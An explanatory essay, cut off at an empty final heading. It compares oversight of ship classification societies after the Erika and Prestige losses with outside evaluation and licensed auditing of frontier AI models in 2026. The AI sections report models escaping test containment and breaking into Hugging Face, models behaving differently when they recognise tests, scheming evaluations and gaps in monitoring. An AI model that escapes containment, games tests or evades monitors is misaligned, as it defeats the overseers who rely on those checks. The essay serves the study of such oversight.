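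A classification society publishes technical rules for ships, checks new ships against them and surveys each ship periodically throughout its working life. A ship that meets the rules is "in class", and an owner will struggle to insure or find cargo for a ship that is not. Governments also authorise societies to issue the safety certificates that international conventions require, so one society can serve an owner and a government at once. The Italian society RINA certified the tanker Erika for both its owner and Malta, according to ITIC's *Erika*, an account from an insurer of shipping professionals.

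A ship's owner chooses the classification society and pays it. A surveyor who finds a defect can impose a condition of class, an order to make a repair or arrange a further survey by a certain date. An owner who dislikes the order can look for a more lenient society, a practice called class-hopping. The largest societies belong to the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), whose members class more than 90% of the world's cargo tonnage, but many smaller ones operate outside it.

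### The Erika and the Prestige

On 12 December 1999 the 24-year-old Erika broke in two off Brittany. It was carrying 31,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil and spilled between 19,000 and 20,000 tonnes, according to Cedre, a French centre that studies water pollution. The law firm Hesketh Henry traced the ship's later history:

| Year | Name | Flag | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Fahe Energy | Liberia | American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) |
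| 1990 | Prime Noble | Malta | ABS |
| 1993 | Prime Noble | Malta | Bureau Veritas |
| 1994 | Nobless | Malta | Bureau Veritas |
| 1996 | Erika | Malta | Bureau Veritas |
| 1998 | Erika | Malta | RINA |

Liability Risk and Insurance's *Others sink in Erika's wake* counted four societies that had classed the Erika during its life and argued that class-hopping was too easy. Port inspectors examined the ship 16 times between 1991 and 1999 and detained it five times. Oil companies also inspected it. According to Hesketh Henry, none of these inspections revealed a major structural fault.

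RINA surveyed the Erika in Sicily on 24 November 1999. It required further measurements of the steel's thickness to be taken within two months but let the ship keep trading, as The Motorship's *Erika loss raises questions* reported. The ship sank 18 days after the survey. French investigators described the hull as a patchwork of metal sheets and found corrosion beyond the societies' own limits, according to MarineLink's *Sunken Tanker in State of Corrosion* (2000).

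RINA's chief executive said that the Erika's sister ships had also suffered structural problems, three of them serious, and that no information about this had been available. RINA recommended that societies exchange all their information when a ship changes class, MarineLink reported. With those records, surveyors would have known where to look. But RINA had supervised substantial repairs to the Erika in 1998 and surveyed it less than three weeks before it sank, so missing records cannot be the whole explanation.

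The Prestige, a 26-year-old tanker carrying about 77,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil, broke up off north-western Spain in November 2002. ABS had classed it since its construction and had surveyed it in Dubai that May. The ship had never changed societies, so no rival had taken over its file or carried out an entry survey. Spain sued ABS in New York and lost in 2012 because the court found no evidence that ABS had been reckless. If a society can avoid liability after such a loss, the threat of lawsuits gives it little reason to be strict.

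### Moving a ship under the current rules

IACS already had rules for transfers, and it has tightened them many times. IACS's *Procedure for Transfer of Class* (2021) sets out these steps, which later revisions have changed only in detail:

1. Within two working days of the owner's request, the new society notifies the old one. The old society then has two working days to list the ship's overdue surveys and conditions of class.
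2. The new society may not certify the ship for trading until the owner has dealt with everything overdue. If the ship is at least 15 years old, the old society has to confirm this itself.
3. The new society carries out an entry survey, even if the records are up to date. For a ship under five years old, an ordinary annual survey is enough. A ship of 20 years or more needs a survey on the scale of the most thorough periodic one.
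4. Within a month of the request, the old society makes its survey records available, including the thickness measurements from the last major survey.

IACS's *Technical Background (TB) documents for PRs issued after 1 July 2009* (2025) records that some societies had handed over the report of a ship's last major survey but withheld the thickness measurements, arguing that the owner should supply them. IACS closed this gap with a revision in 2012.

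If a society has ordered $2 million of repairs and the deadline has passed, the owner gains nothing by moving the ship to another society, because the new society must require the same repairs. But an owner who expects such an order at the next survey can switch societies before that survey takes place. The new society's entry survey is then the main protection, and on a 12-year-old ship it covers only some of the ballast and cargo spaces. If one of ten ballast tanks is badly corroded and the surveyor picks three at random, there is a 70% chance of missing it.

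The old society has less reason than usual to be lenient, since the owner is already leaving. But it may still hope to keep the owner's other ships, and an owner with 40 ships can move them one at a time. Like a successor under audit rotation, the new society may keep quiet about its predecessor's mistakes for fear of retaliation. Under the procedure, societies are also supposed to settle differences privately before they use IACS's complaints process. This probably resolves most disputes quickly, but it also makes it easy for societies to hide leniency toward each other.

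EU law has made the main duties binding on the societies it recognises. *Regulation (EC) No 391/2009 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009) requires the old society to give the new one a ship's complete history when the ship transfers. Societies must also send details of transfers, including conditions of class, to the port inspectors' database within 72 hours. They must publish most of these details, but not conditions that are not yet overdue. The deadline on RINA's order for the Erika was still weeks away when the ship sank, so the public would not have learned of the order under this rule either.

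Some governments apply IACS's procedure to ships under their flags. The Liberia Maritime Authority's *Change of Class* (2025) adopts it, with exceptions, for Liberia's fleet, one of the world's largest.

### Who checks the societies

IACS members must also follow a common quality scheme, which covers their management systems and their compliance with IACS rules. During a transition that ended by January 2011, auditors employed by IACS assessed each society, and the chairman of IACS's council certified the result. The post rotates among members each year, so the chairman who certified a society came from a rival or, in some years, from the society itself.

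Outside certification firms have since taken over these inspections. BSI, a British certifier, attests in its *IACS Statement of Compliance* that ABS complied with the scheme in 2024. But each society chooses its own certifier and presumably pays it, just as shipowners choose and pay the societies that inspect their ships.

The 2009 regulation required all recognised societies to set up and maintain a joint, independent entity to assess and certify their quality systems, which no society can replace with a more lenient one. The societies founded it in London in November 2010 as a non-profit company, and the European Commission was "in general satisfied" with its development, according to Parltrack, a site that follows EU legislation. The regulation does not specify who pays for the entity, but the societies' duty to maintain it presumably includes covering its costs. They must also give it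 the means to do its work, a protection that the American accountants' Public Oversight Board lacked when the profession capped its budget.

The joint entity looks mainly at management systems, so, like a peer reviewer, it could pass a society whose paperwork is better than its surveys. The Commission assesses each society at least every two years and may also inspect ships at random. It can fine a society up to 5% of its average annual turnover from the work the regulation covers, and withdraw its recognition if its failures make it an unacceptable threat to safety or the environment.

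A dispute over dual class, in which two societies class the same ship, suggests that the societies need this outside pressure. In 2019 the Commission complained that the two societies' responsibilities were unclear. Most members of IACS's survey panel thought the existing rules adequate and proposed only a small amendment. The Commission objected again, and IACS revised the rules in 2020. It revised them again in June 2024, after a letter in 2022 and two rounds of meetings. The 2024 version, which took effect in January 2025, lists the minimum set of plans the second society must review when a ship is under construction. Without a minimum, the second society could have ended up doing little real checking, like Denmark's "lunch auditor".

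### What port inspections reveal

Port inspectors work for governments and choose which foreign ships to board, so their results do not depend on what the societies report. Under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU), European and Canadian authorities share their results and publish a ranking of societies, based on ship detentions for which they hold the society responsible. The 2009 regulation requires the Commission to pay particular attention to this kind of data when it sets criteria for judging societies.

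The large IACS members have generally ranked near the top, while the lowest-ranked societies have mostly been small ones outside the association. The difference in detention rates doesn't show that the large societies' surveys make ships safer, because owners of bad ships look for lenient societies and a strict society can improve its figures by dropping bad ships. After the Erika sank, RINA withdrew class from 22 ships in three months, including six tankers over 25 years old, according to MarineLink's *RINA Strikes 22 Ships From Register* (2000).

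Suppose a society classes 1,000 ships and ports detain 30 of them in a year, a rate of 3%. The society then expels 20 ships, including ten that ports would have detained. Its rate falls to about 2%, but if another society accepts the 20 ships, just as many dangerous ships will arrive at ports as before.

Small societies are also hard to judge. A good society with a true detention rate of 1% has a 12% chance of at least two detentions in 60 inspections, while a bad one with a true rate of 3% has a 16% chance of none. The regulation allows the Commission to take the circumstances of small societies into account, which is fair to them but makes it easier for a bad one to escape notice.

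Port inspections are also better at finding faulty equipment than structural faults. An inspector can test a lifeboat or a fire pump in an afternoon, but will rarely climb through the ballast tanks of a loaded tanker. The Erika's detentions suggested that the ship was poorly run, but not that it was about to break in half.

Losses are a more direct measure, but too many things changed at once to credit the societies with the improvement. Tanker spills of more than 700 tonnes fell from nearly eight a year in the 1990s to about two in the 2010s, but they had already fallen by about two thirds between the 1970s and the 1990s, before most of these reforms. The EU also sped up the removal of single-hull tankers after the Erika and Prestige accidents, both of which involved such ships. Removing those tankers probably did more to prevent spills than any change in how societies exchange files.

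### The competition case

In January 2008 the European Commission began investigating whether IACS had broken competition law. The Commission was concerned that IACS might have kept outside societies from joining, taking part in its technical working groups and seeing the background to its rules, according to its *Antitrust* (2009). Exclusion puts a society at a commercial disadvantage, because many cargo insurers offer their standard terms only for ships classed by an IACS member.

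The case ended in October 2009 without a fine or a finding that IACS had broken the law. IACS's *Case COMP/39416 Ship Classification* set out commitments that bound the association for five years. It published membership criteria, created an independent board to hear appeals, opened its working groups to outsiders and let anyone use its technical rules free of charge. It also agreed to move quality audits to the outside certifiers, so a newcomer no longer needed its rivals to certify its work. *EU regulators set to close antitrust case against IACS* (Foo, 2009) reported shortly before the decision that nobody expected major changes to what IACS had offered.

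Membership did open somewhat when societies from India, Croatia and Poland became full members in 2010 and 2011. Outsiders have shown less interest in the working groups, or have found them less welcoming. IACS's records of the 11 revisions to its transfer rules between 2012 and 2024 list no participants from outside the association. Existing members still decide who joins. A panel of three council members reviews each application, the full council votes on it, and an applicant that fails must wait a year before reapplying.

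A body through which rivals monitor each other needs some power to exclude. Otherwise, a society could join, ignore the transfer rules and attract owners of substandard ships. But members can also use that power to keep out a competent newcomer and cite strict standards as the reason. Lloyd's List (2009) recalled that when three large societies announced a tougher safety regime than IACS's in about 2001, others feared the creation of a "super-IACS". The announcement could have been a sincere attempt to raise standards and still have harmed smaller rivals. A society can also be excluded for reasons unrelated to safety. In March 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, IACS removed the Russian society because of sanctions.

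Cooperation on standards can also reduce the differences that make a second opinion useful. IACS's common rules are minimums. Each society may set stricter rules but risks losing clients if it does, so the minimum can easily become the norm. If that minimum allows too much corrosion, every member will pass the same weak hull. The 2009 regulation nevertheless requires recognised societies to consult each other and aim for harmonised rules, which prevents them from competing by offering laxer ones.

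The transfer procedure could help societies keep fees high, although the Commission's case concerned access, not fees. Secret discounts tend to break up agreements on fees, because a firm can win clients before its rivals notice. Under the transfer procedure, the old society learns within two working days which rival its client has approached, and can retaliate by undercutting that rival elsewhere. Auditors in other fields who have to exchange files, including AI auditors, could face the same problem. One remedy would be for a neutral office to pass on the ship's records and withhold the new society's name until the transfer is complete. The old society needs to know that the ship is leaving, but it can list the overdue repairs without knowing which society the ship is joining.

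## The outside evaluators of frontier AI models in 2026

Outside evaluators of frontier models, the most capable AI systems, see only what the developer agrees to show them. NPR reported in autumn 2026 that no law required developers to let third parties evaluate their models, and that the EU's AI Act only recommended it. By contrast, when a ship moves to a new classification society, the new society has a right to the old one's records.

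An evaluator usually gives a model questions or simulated tasks and studies its responses. Some tests measure what the model can do, for example in hacking or biology, and others check for behaviour such as lying. Evaluators may also examine the developer's safety procedures.

### Who examines the models, and who pays

METR, a nonprofit with fewer than 50 full-time staff, relies on donations. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, according to CNBC (2026). It received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. The two figures are not directly comparable, because donors may spread a commitment over several years. Still, METR evidently does not need developers' fees to survive.

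METR's policy is to take no payment from AI companies or their employees. Without the rule on employees, people with valuable shares in a developer could fund its evaluator through donations. METR took no money from OpenAI for investigating how the company's models escaped containment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI software.

Redwood Research, Transluce and SecureBio are also nonprofits. Redwood studies how people could lose control of AI systems, and SecureBio specializes in biology. Apollo Research tests for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers' intentions. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government, so developers can't cut its budget, but it still needs them to share their unreleased models. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI included among its outside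 testers the British institute, its American counterpart, METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs, a commercial firm now called Irregular.

Accenture's evaluators at Anthropic come from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, and Anthropic pays for their work directly. CNBC reported that Anthropic justified the payment by the urgency of the work and said there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding in the long term.

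Private investors are also funding evaluators. Vals AI, which tests how well models perform tasks from particular industries, announced a $40 million funding round in August and has grown from eight employees to about 30 this year. Investors' money can help a young firm refuse a difficult client, but investors eventually expect profits, which have to come from customers.

### Dependence without fees

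An evaluator that refuses fees can still lose access to developers' models. Suppose four developers each provide a quarter of the unreleased models its work depends on. If access is as valuable to the evaluator as profit is to an ordinary auditor, DeAngelo's argument applies, and the evaluator benefits from softening a finding for one developer whenever the chance of detection is below 25%. A 15% cap, which requires at least seven clients, would be hard to apply to access, since only six companies signed the White House accord. DeAngelo's assumption that an exposed auditor loses everything seems plausible for a nonprofit whose donors pay for honest results.

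Developers also decide how much time evaluators get. NPR reported that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model before release, but SecureBio got four. SecureBio reduced the scope of its tests. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

A short test can produce a mild report even if everyone is honest. If an evaluator has a 10% chance of finding a particular flaw on each day of testing, it has a 34% chance of finding the flaw within four days and an 88% chance within 20. Developers may keep tests short only because they are rushing to release their models before a competitor does, but readers of the report still learn less. AEF-1 at least asks evaluators to disclose their working conditions, which is how the public learned that SecureBio had four days for testing.

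Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a nonprofit, told NPR that developers have all the bargaining power and can almost dictate terms. This may be too strong, because developers want a credible evaluator to vouch for them, and a well-known one can embarrass a company by refusing its terms. In the autumn of 2026, METR obtained much better terms from Anthropic than evaluators had received before, as described below. A less well-known evaluator would probably find it harder to refuse.

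Shares in a developer can give an evaluator's staff a personal interest in the result. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they are evaluating. Such a rule needs to cover individuals as well as organisations, because a staff member who once worked for the developer may have kept their shares. If that person earns $200,000 a year and holds $2 million of shares, a finding that reduces the share price by 5% costs them half a year's salary.

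Evaluators may also hope to work for a developer later, as Jeffrey Wada hoped to work for KPMG when he leaked its inspection lists. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which sets out its agreements with four evaluators, includes protocols on conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. Such rules can deal with one person changing jobs, but a developer can also buy the whole firm. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), The Information reported that OpenAI had considered paying over $5 billion for Goodfire, one of the four evaluators, and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal makes it harder to suspect Goodfire of seeking a sale, but a cap on existing shareholdings does not address the conflict of interest at an evaluator whose owners hope the developer will buy them out.

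### The same clients and the same suppliers

METR has staff working inside Anthropic and an agreement to assess OpenAI, and SecureBio has evaluated models for both companies. Two evaluators that criticise each other's work are therefore likely to share the clients who see that criticism, and to have little other business if they lose them.

Having the same evaluator at several companies also has advantages, because an evaluator that has seen several companies' safeguards can tell when one of them is unusually careless. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each developer, then combined its findings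 in a public report that disclosed only the non-public information the developers had approved.

Developers worry that evaluators working on their premises could take proprietary information to rivals, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The simplest protection is to hire an evaluator that works for nobody else. But that evaluator would depend on one client for all of its access, so protecting trade secrets can conflict with limiting an evaluator's dependence on any one developer.

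Evaluators and developers can also share a supplier. In 2026, models from more than one developer reached outside systems during tests run with Irregular. One would normally expect the supplier to be responsible for keeping the test environment separate from real systems, and the developer for monitoring its model. If several developers use an environment with the same gap, that gap may cause accidents at all of them, which outsiders could mistake for separate carelessness at each company. A second evaluator that uses the same environment would not be an independent check, even if it had no financial connection with the first.

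Evaluators can also share a dependence on AI tools. Mother Jones reported that the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Two evaluators who rely on the same model for this work could miss the same things.

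### Moving evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. Some of the worst accidents could happen while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, for instance on whether its monitoring covers every use. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently.

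The third problem limits what a second evaluator can add. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, two evaluators who test the finished model will both get a reassuring result, even if they are independent of each other. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company with access like an employee's, can also look at records of what the model did during training and ordinary use.

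In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in embedded evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly did the same and promised "employee-like access". On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR such access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reported that six METR researchers had received company laptops, office space and tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in the largest banks. Unlike those inspectors, whose access a bank cannot end, METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

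METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but may publish without Anthropic's approval. Those in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish the results.

The four assessors that OpenAI announced on 16 November have different tasks:

- Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will examine whether training gives models a reason to subvert human control, whether tests can provoke them to do so, whether they have done so during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.
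- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) that the company's own tests may have missed. OpenAI has also agreed in principle to another METR assessment of its monitoring.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of how well its models follow human intentions, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.
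- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them, although it will also publish findings.

Goodfire's task looks more like consulting than audit, an objection Mowshowitz also makes. Its work is not mainly for readers outside OpenAI, so it is only partly a third-party audit. Apollo's position is less clear-cut. It knows the subject well because it has worked with OpenAI to test training methods meant to prevent scheming, but it may now have to judge methods that its earlier advice helped shape.

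Critics said these agreements fell well short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

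The list of approved employees matters because a company can prepare people it knows an evaluator will meet, much as KPMG improved the files it knew inspectors would open. OpenAI may have made the list only to protect secrets, but evaluators cannot easily tell whether that was the only reason. Letting evaluators choose some employees at random would help.

METR's work at OpenAI is also less extensive than METR proposed. OpenAI acknowledged this in a footnote, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. METR can set its own priorities, but only within the training run that OpenAI chose and the agreed access.

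### Who decides what the public reads

Access is of little use to outsiders if the developer can stop an evaluator from publishing. Before Anthropic's announcement, researchers and evaluators were already concerned that developers could influence reviews through publication restrictions and control over information, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The main arrangements differ considerably:

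| Assessment | Who controls publication |
|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR, without prior approval. Anthropic may request removals in narrow categories, and METR may discuss them publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Anthropic must give permission |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | METR and Redwood published a broad summary. OpenAI could redact it, and they could not disclose the redactions independently |
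| Apollo at OpenAI, announced in November 2026 | Apollo publishes two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, and Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions |

Everyone accepts that some details should stay secret, such as customers' data and exact methods for defeating a safeguard, which could help criminals. The dispute is about who decides what to withhold. An opinion article in the Financial Express reports that Amodei has argued that evaluators should publish key findings without editorial control. The article proposes that companies should be able to correct facts and point out security risks, while an independent security expert decides what to withhold. This would be fairer than leaving the decision to the developer, though somebody would still have to choose and pay the expert.

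The right to disclose a redaction is valuable because it helps readers judge which reassuring reports to trust. Suppose that evaluators write 100 reports, that 20 contain a serious finding, and that developers remove the finding from ten. If nobody may mention the removals, readers see 90 reassuring reports, ten of which are misleading. Now suppose that evaluators must disclose removals, and that developers also remove details, for good reasons, from 30 of the 80 reports with no serious finding. Readers can trust the 50 reassuring reports with no removals, and they know that some of the other 40 may be missing a serious finding. If evaluators can also say when a removal affects their conclusion, readers can identify the ten misleading reports.

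Apollo's agreement also bars it from publishing information based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings. But employees are most useful when they know something that the files do not show, and Apollo will find that information hardest to establish on its own.

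Developers can also delay bad news. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, OpenAI wants assessors to allow time to fix problems before publication. Security researchers often do the same, for good reason, but the delay becomes a problem when nobody checks the repairs. In their summer review of OpenAI's monitoring system, METR and Redwood found several vulnerabilities, one of which could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every vulnerability that affected safeguards in use, but they said they had not verified this. A second visit, like the back-checks in Gujarat, would have given readers independent evidence about the fixes.

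In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what a spokesperson called "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC reported that OpenAI disputed this and said it was committed to embedding external assessors and was finalising contracts with them.

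These statements alone do not show who is right. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees may become more cautious, and Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. An employee who is unsure what the rules allow has little to gain from talking to an evaluator and could lose their job. Anthropic, by contrast, encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks. Written protection from dismissal would probably reassure staff more than encouragement does.

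### Do the evaluators check one another?

Evaluators of the same model often test it for different things. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of long autonomous tasks, scheming and deception, the planning of laboratory work, and hacking. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, Apollo Research's *Scheming research* listed an assessment of its strategic deception, scheming and sabotage. METR estimated how long a task the model could complete. A finding that a model rarely deceives people does not contradict a finding that it can work alone for many hours.

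This division of labour covers more risks for the same money, but it provides weaker mutual monitoring than two agencies rating the same bond. If Apollo overlooks a form of deception, a test of how long the model can work is unlikely to reveal the mistake.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes a closer equivalent of a back-check, in which an outside assessor repeats tests to see whether the results hold up. It suggests concentrating on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a danger threshold. The assessor may need a nearly identical version of the model and a complete record of the original test, including the exact wording of the questions, because small changes in wording can alter the answers. A model may respond differently even to identical questions. Evaluators also lack common technical standards, which makes their results hard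 to compare.

For these reasons, disagreement between two evaluators is poor evidence that either was lenient. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of trials and two honest evaluators each run 20. Each has a 36% chance of seeing no misbehaviour, so 46% of the time only one of them will report it. With 100 trials each, this happens only about 1% of the time. A regulator that punished evaluators for disagreeing, as in the two-auditor game, would first have to make sure they had run enough trials under the same conditions.

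The summer review by METR and Redwood resembled a joint audit. Each sent one researcher, and both researchers had access to OpenAI's internal code and documents and to some of its technical staff. But they worked under OpenAI's conditions, and outsiders got a single summary instead of two opinions to compare.

According to VentureBeat, the developers OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and Anthropic argued that such comparisons help because no single team can explore every useful test. The American accountants' programme prohibited reciprocal reviews like this one.

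OpenAI's November agreements give evaluators more chances to expose each other's mistakes. Transluce will judge whether the company's tests of its models have gaps, and METR will look for misbehaviour that those tests and the company's monitors missed. If Transluce approves a test and METR then finds serious misbehaviour that the test should have caught, Transluce's judgement will look doubtful. Apollo's question of whether anyone could detect a model's reasoning about subversion also overlaps with METR's planned work on monitoring.

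The overlap will help only if the evaluators see comparable evidence. OpenAI negotiated separate terms with Apollo and METR, so they may study different versions of a model or different records of its behaviour. If their conclusions then conflict, both could still be right about what they saw. Disagreements would be much easier to interpret if both evaluators received the same sample of records and neither saw the other's conclusions before finishing its own.

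## Laws and proposals for licensed, competing AI auditors

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic chose their own evaluators and negotiated separate terms with each. Under several laws and proposals, a government would decide which evaluators are qualified, and each developer would choose among them. California enacted a voluntary version in September 2026. Congress is considering a bill that would make such checks compulsory for the largest developers.

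### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic first published the idea in 2019. In a regulatory market, as Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, define it, the government requires companies to buy regulatory services from a private regulator. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in the journal version of *Regulatory Markets*, give the example of AI models that might help someone make a biological weapon:

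1. The government sets a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed testing company.
2. It states the outcome it wants, such as high confidence that attackers using the best known methods cannot get help from the model in making certain toxins.
3. A group of experts decides which testing companies can deliver that outcome, and licenses them.
4. Each developer chooses a licensed company and pays its fees. It can switch to another later.
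5. The experts keep checking the testing companies' methods and results. The government can suspend or revoke a licence, or attach conditions to it.

The private regulators could do more than report. With authority from the government, they could also fine their clients or order changes.

Hadfield and Clark mainly want to attract investment. They think AI is developing too fast for officials to write detailed technical rules, and that governments are bad at inventing the testing tools needed. Private regulators competing for clients would have a reason to develop these tools. The government would also have fewer organisations to supervise, perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. That advantage largely disappears for frontier models, because there would be about as many regulators as leading developers.

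### Fathom's version

Fathom, a nonprofit led by Andrew Freedman, promotes a version built on independent verification organizations (IVOs). Hadfield and Freedman explain in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that several IVOs would compete for licences to verify each kind of claim, such as a claim about child safety or biological risk. The IVOs would design and run the tests themselves. The government could revoke an IVO's licence if its plan proved misleading, if it lost its independence, or if its methods became obsolete.

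Developers would opt in, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. Hadfield and Freedman expect them to do so because verification would help them in court, lower their insurance premiums and qualify them for some contracts. Under a bill in Ohio, for example, a court would presume that a verified developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise.

Because verification is voluntary, an IVO can only be so strict before developers opt out. Suppose verification is worth 50 to a developer, and a strict IVO would demand safeguards costing 70 while a lenient one would demand safeguards costing 20. The developer will hire the lenient IVO if it can find one, and otherwise go unverified. Making every IVO strict would drive this developer out of the scheme, unless the government also made verification worth more than 70.

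Freedman and Hadfield (2026) point out that the public knew about the hacking incidents of summer 2026 only because the companies chose to disclose them. This is a good argument for outside verification, but it supports a compulsory scheme better than a voluntary one, because a company that wanted to hide an incident could decline to hire a verifier.

### What is meant to prevent a race to leniency

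Hadfield and Clark want private regulators to compete on cost and efficiency, but not on how well they protect the public. Every regulator would have to achieve the outcomes set by the government to keep its licence. Developers could then switch to a cheaper regulator but would gain nothing by looking for a more lenient one.

This works well if the government can measure outcomes quickly. Suppose two regulators each oversee self-driving cars that travel 100 million miles a year. The strict regulator's clients have 200 accidents and the lenient one's have 300. Luck would typically change these totals by only 15 or so, so the government could see the difference from one year's figures.

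Catastrophes are so rare that a government could learn very little about which verifier is lenient from a decade without one. If a strict verifier's clients have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, they have a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one. If a lenient verifier doubles the yearly risk to 2%, the chance is still 82%.

The government would therefore have to check something that happens more often. Hadfield and Clark suggest that officials could examine random samples of transactions at banks, or try to hack the software of drones that a private regulator had approved. For frontier models, officials could repeat some of a verifier's tests, much as engineers repeated the pollution readings in Gujarat. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that governments find it hard to recruit the technical staff this would require.

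They also expect private regulators to watch one another, and perhaps to expose a competitor that cheats to win market share. But the plan includes no special reward for doing so. If one of five equal verifiers lost its licence, its clients would have to move, and the verifier that exposed it could expect to gain about a quarter of them. It might gain fewer, because clients who chose a lenient verifier may avoid the one that exposed it. It would also need evidence, and verifiers normally see only what their rivals publish.

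Hadfield and Clark recognise that private regulators might collude or one might dominate the market. They suggest competition law, limits on market share and rules that make it easier for developers to switch regulators. However, easier switching also makes a developer's threat to leave a strict regulator more credible. Hadfield and Clark also warn that a competitive market may be impossible if only two or three companies develop a particular kind of AI, because competition requires each regulator to have several clients and be at risk of losing some.

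A global market could support more regulators. In one of their examples, seven private regulators check whether facial recognition systems treat different groups equally. Three audit the training data, three run statistical tests on the results, and one uses jury-like panels of people. Each country licenses the regulators whose methods it trusts. If a company's regulator lacks a licence in one country, the company might hire a second regulator so that it can sell there. Two regulators using different methods would then examine the same product, and they would be less likely to share a blind spot than two using the same method. But the company could avoid the second examination by choosing a regulator licensed everywhere.

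### The objection from credit ratings

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, AI policy researcher Keller Scholl says he thinks verifiers would behave like the credit rating agencies before the financial crisis. The government certified those agencies too. A strict agency lost business immediately, whereas the penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened an agency's survival. Scholl expects verifiers to do the minimum that the government requires and compete on speed and cost.

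He adds that customers may not demand anything better. The buyer of a building wants it to be fireproof, but the buyer of an AI system may not bear most of the harm it could cause. Some buyers might prefer a lightly checked product because its developer would have spent more on useful features.

Hadfield and Clark had discussed the agencies before Scholl's article, and their explanation is the best available reply. They blame poor oversight, since the agencies were shielded from liability for their mistakes and had no formal government supervision, whereas a private regulator would have to show good results to keep its licence. Hadfield and Clark warn that the model fails if a government is unwilling to supervise the regulators or pay for that supervision.

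Supervision based on results would still have come too late for the securities that failed in the crisis. Supervisors could have acted earlier if they had read the rating agencies' files, because the agencies were approving larger AAA tranches than their own models justified. The same approach might work for AI. A verifier could commit to a method before testing a model, and officials could investigate whenever it departed from that method in the client's favour. This wouldn't help if the method was too lenient.

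Scholl also argues that assigning verifiers at random would remove the competition that is supposed to encourage innovation. Verifiers would no longer compete for clients, but they could still compete for assignments if the government gave more work to those whose findings held up when someone repeated the tests. They would then have a reason to develop better tests. They would have less reason to cut costs or finish quickly, so Scholl is right that part of the original case for a market would be lost.

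LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer would assess the developer's risks and lose its own money if it underestimated them, so it would have more reason to be accurate than a verifier paid a fixed fee. But an insurer can't lose more than it owns. If it has $10 billion and an accident causes $100 billion of damage, it has little financial reason to worry about the other $90 billion. Insurers also compete for customers, and Hadfield and Freedman argue that insurers cannot price AI risks until governments set clear rules on liability.

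### What California's SB 813 requires

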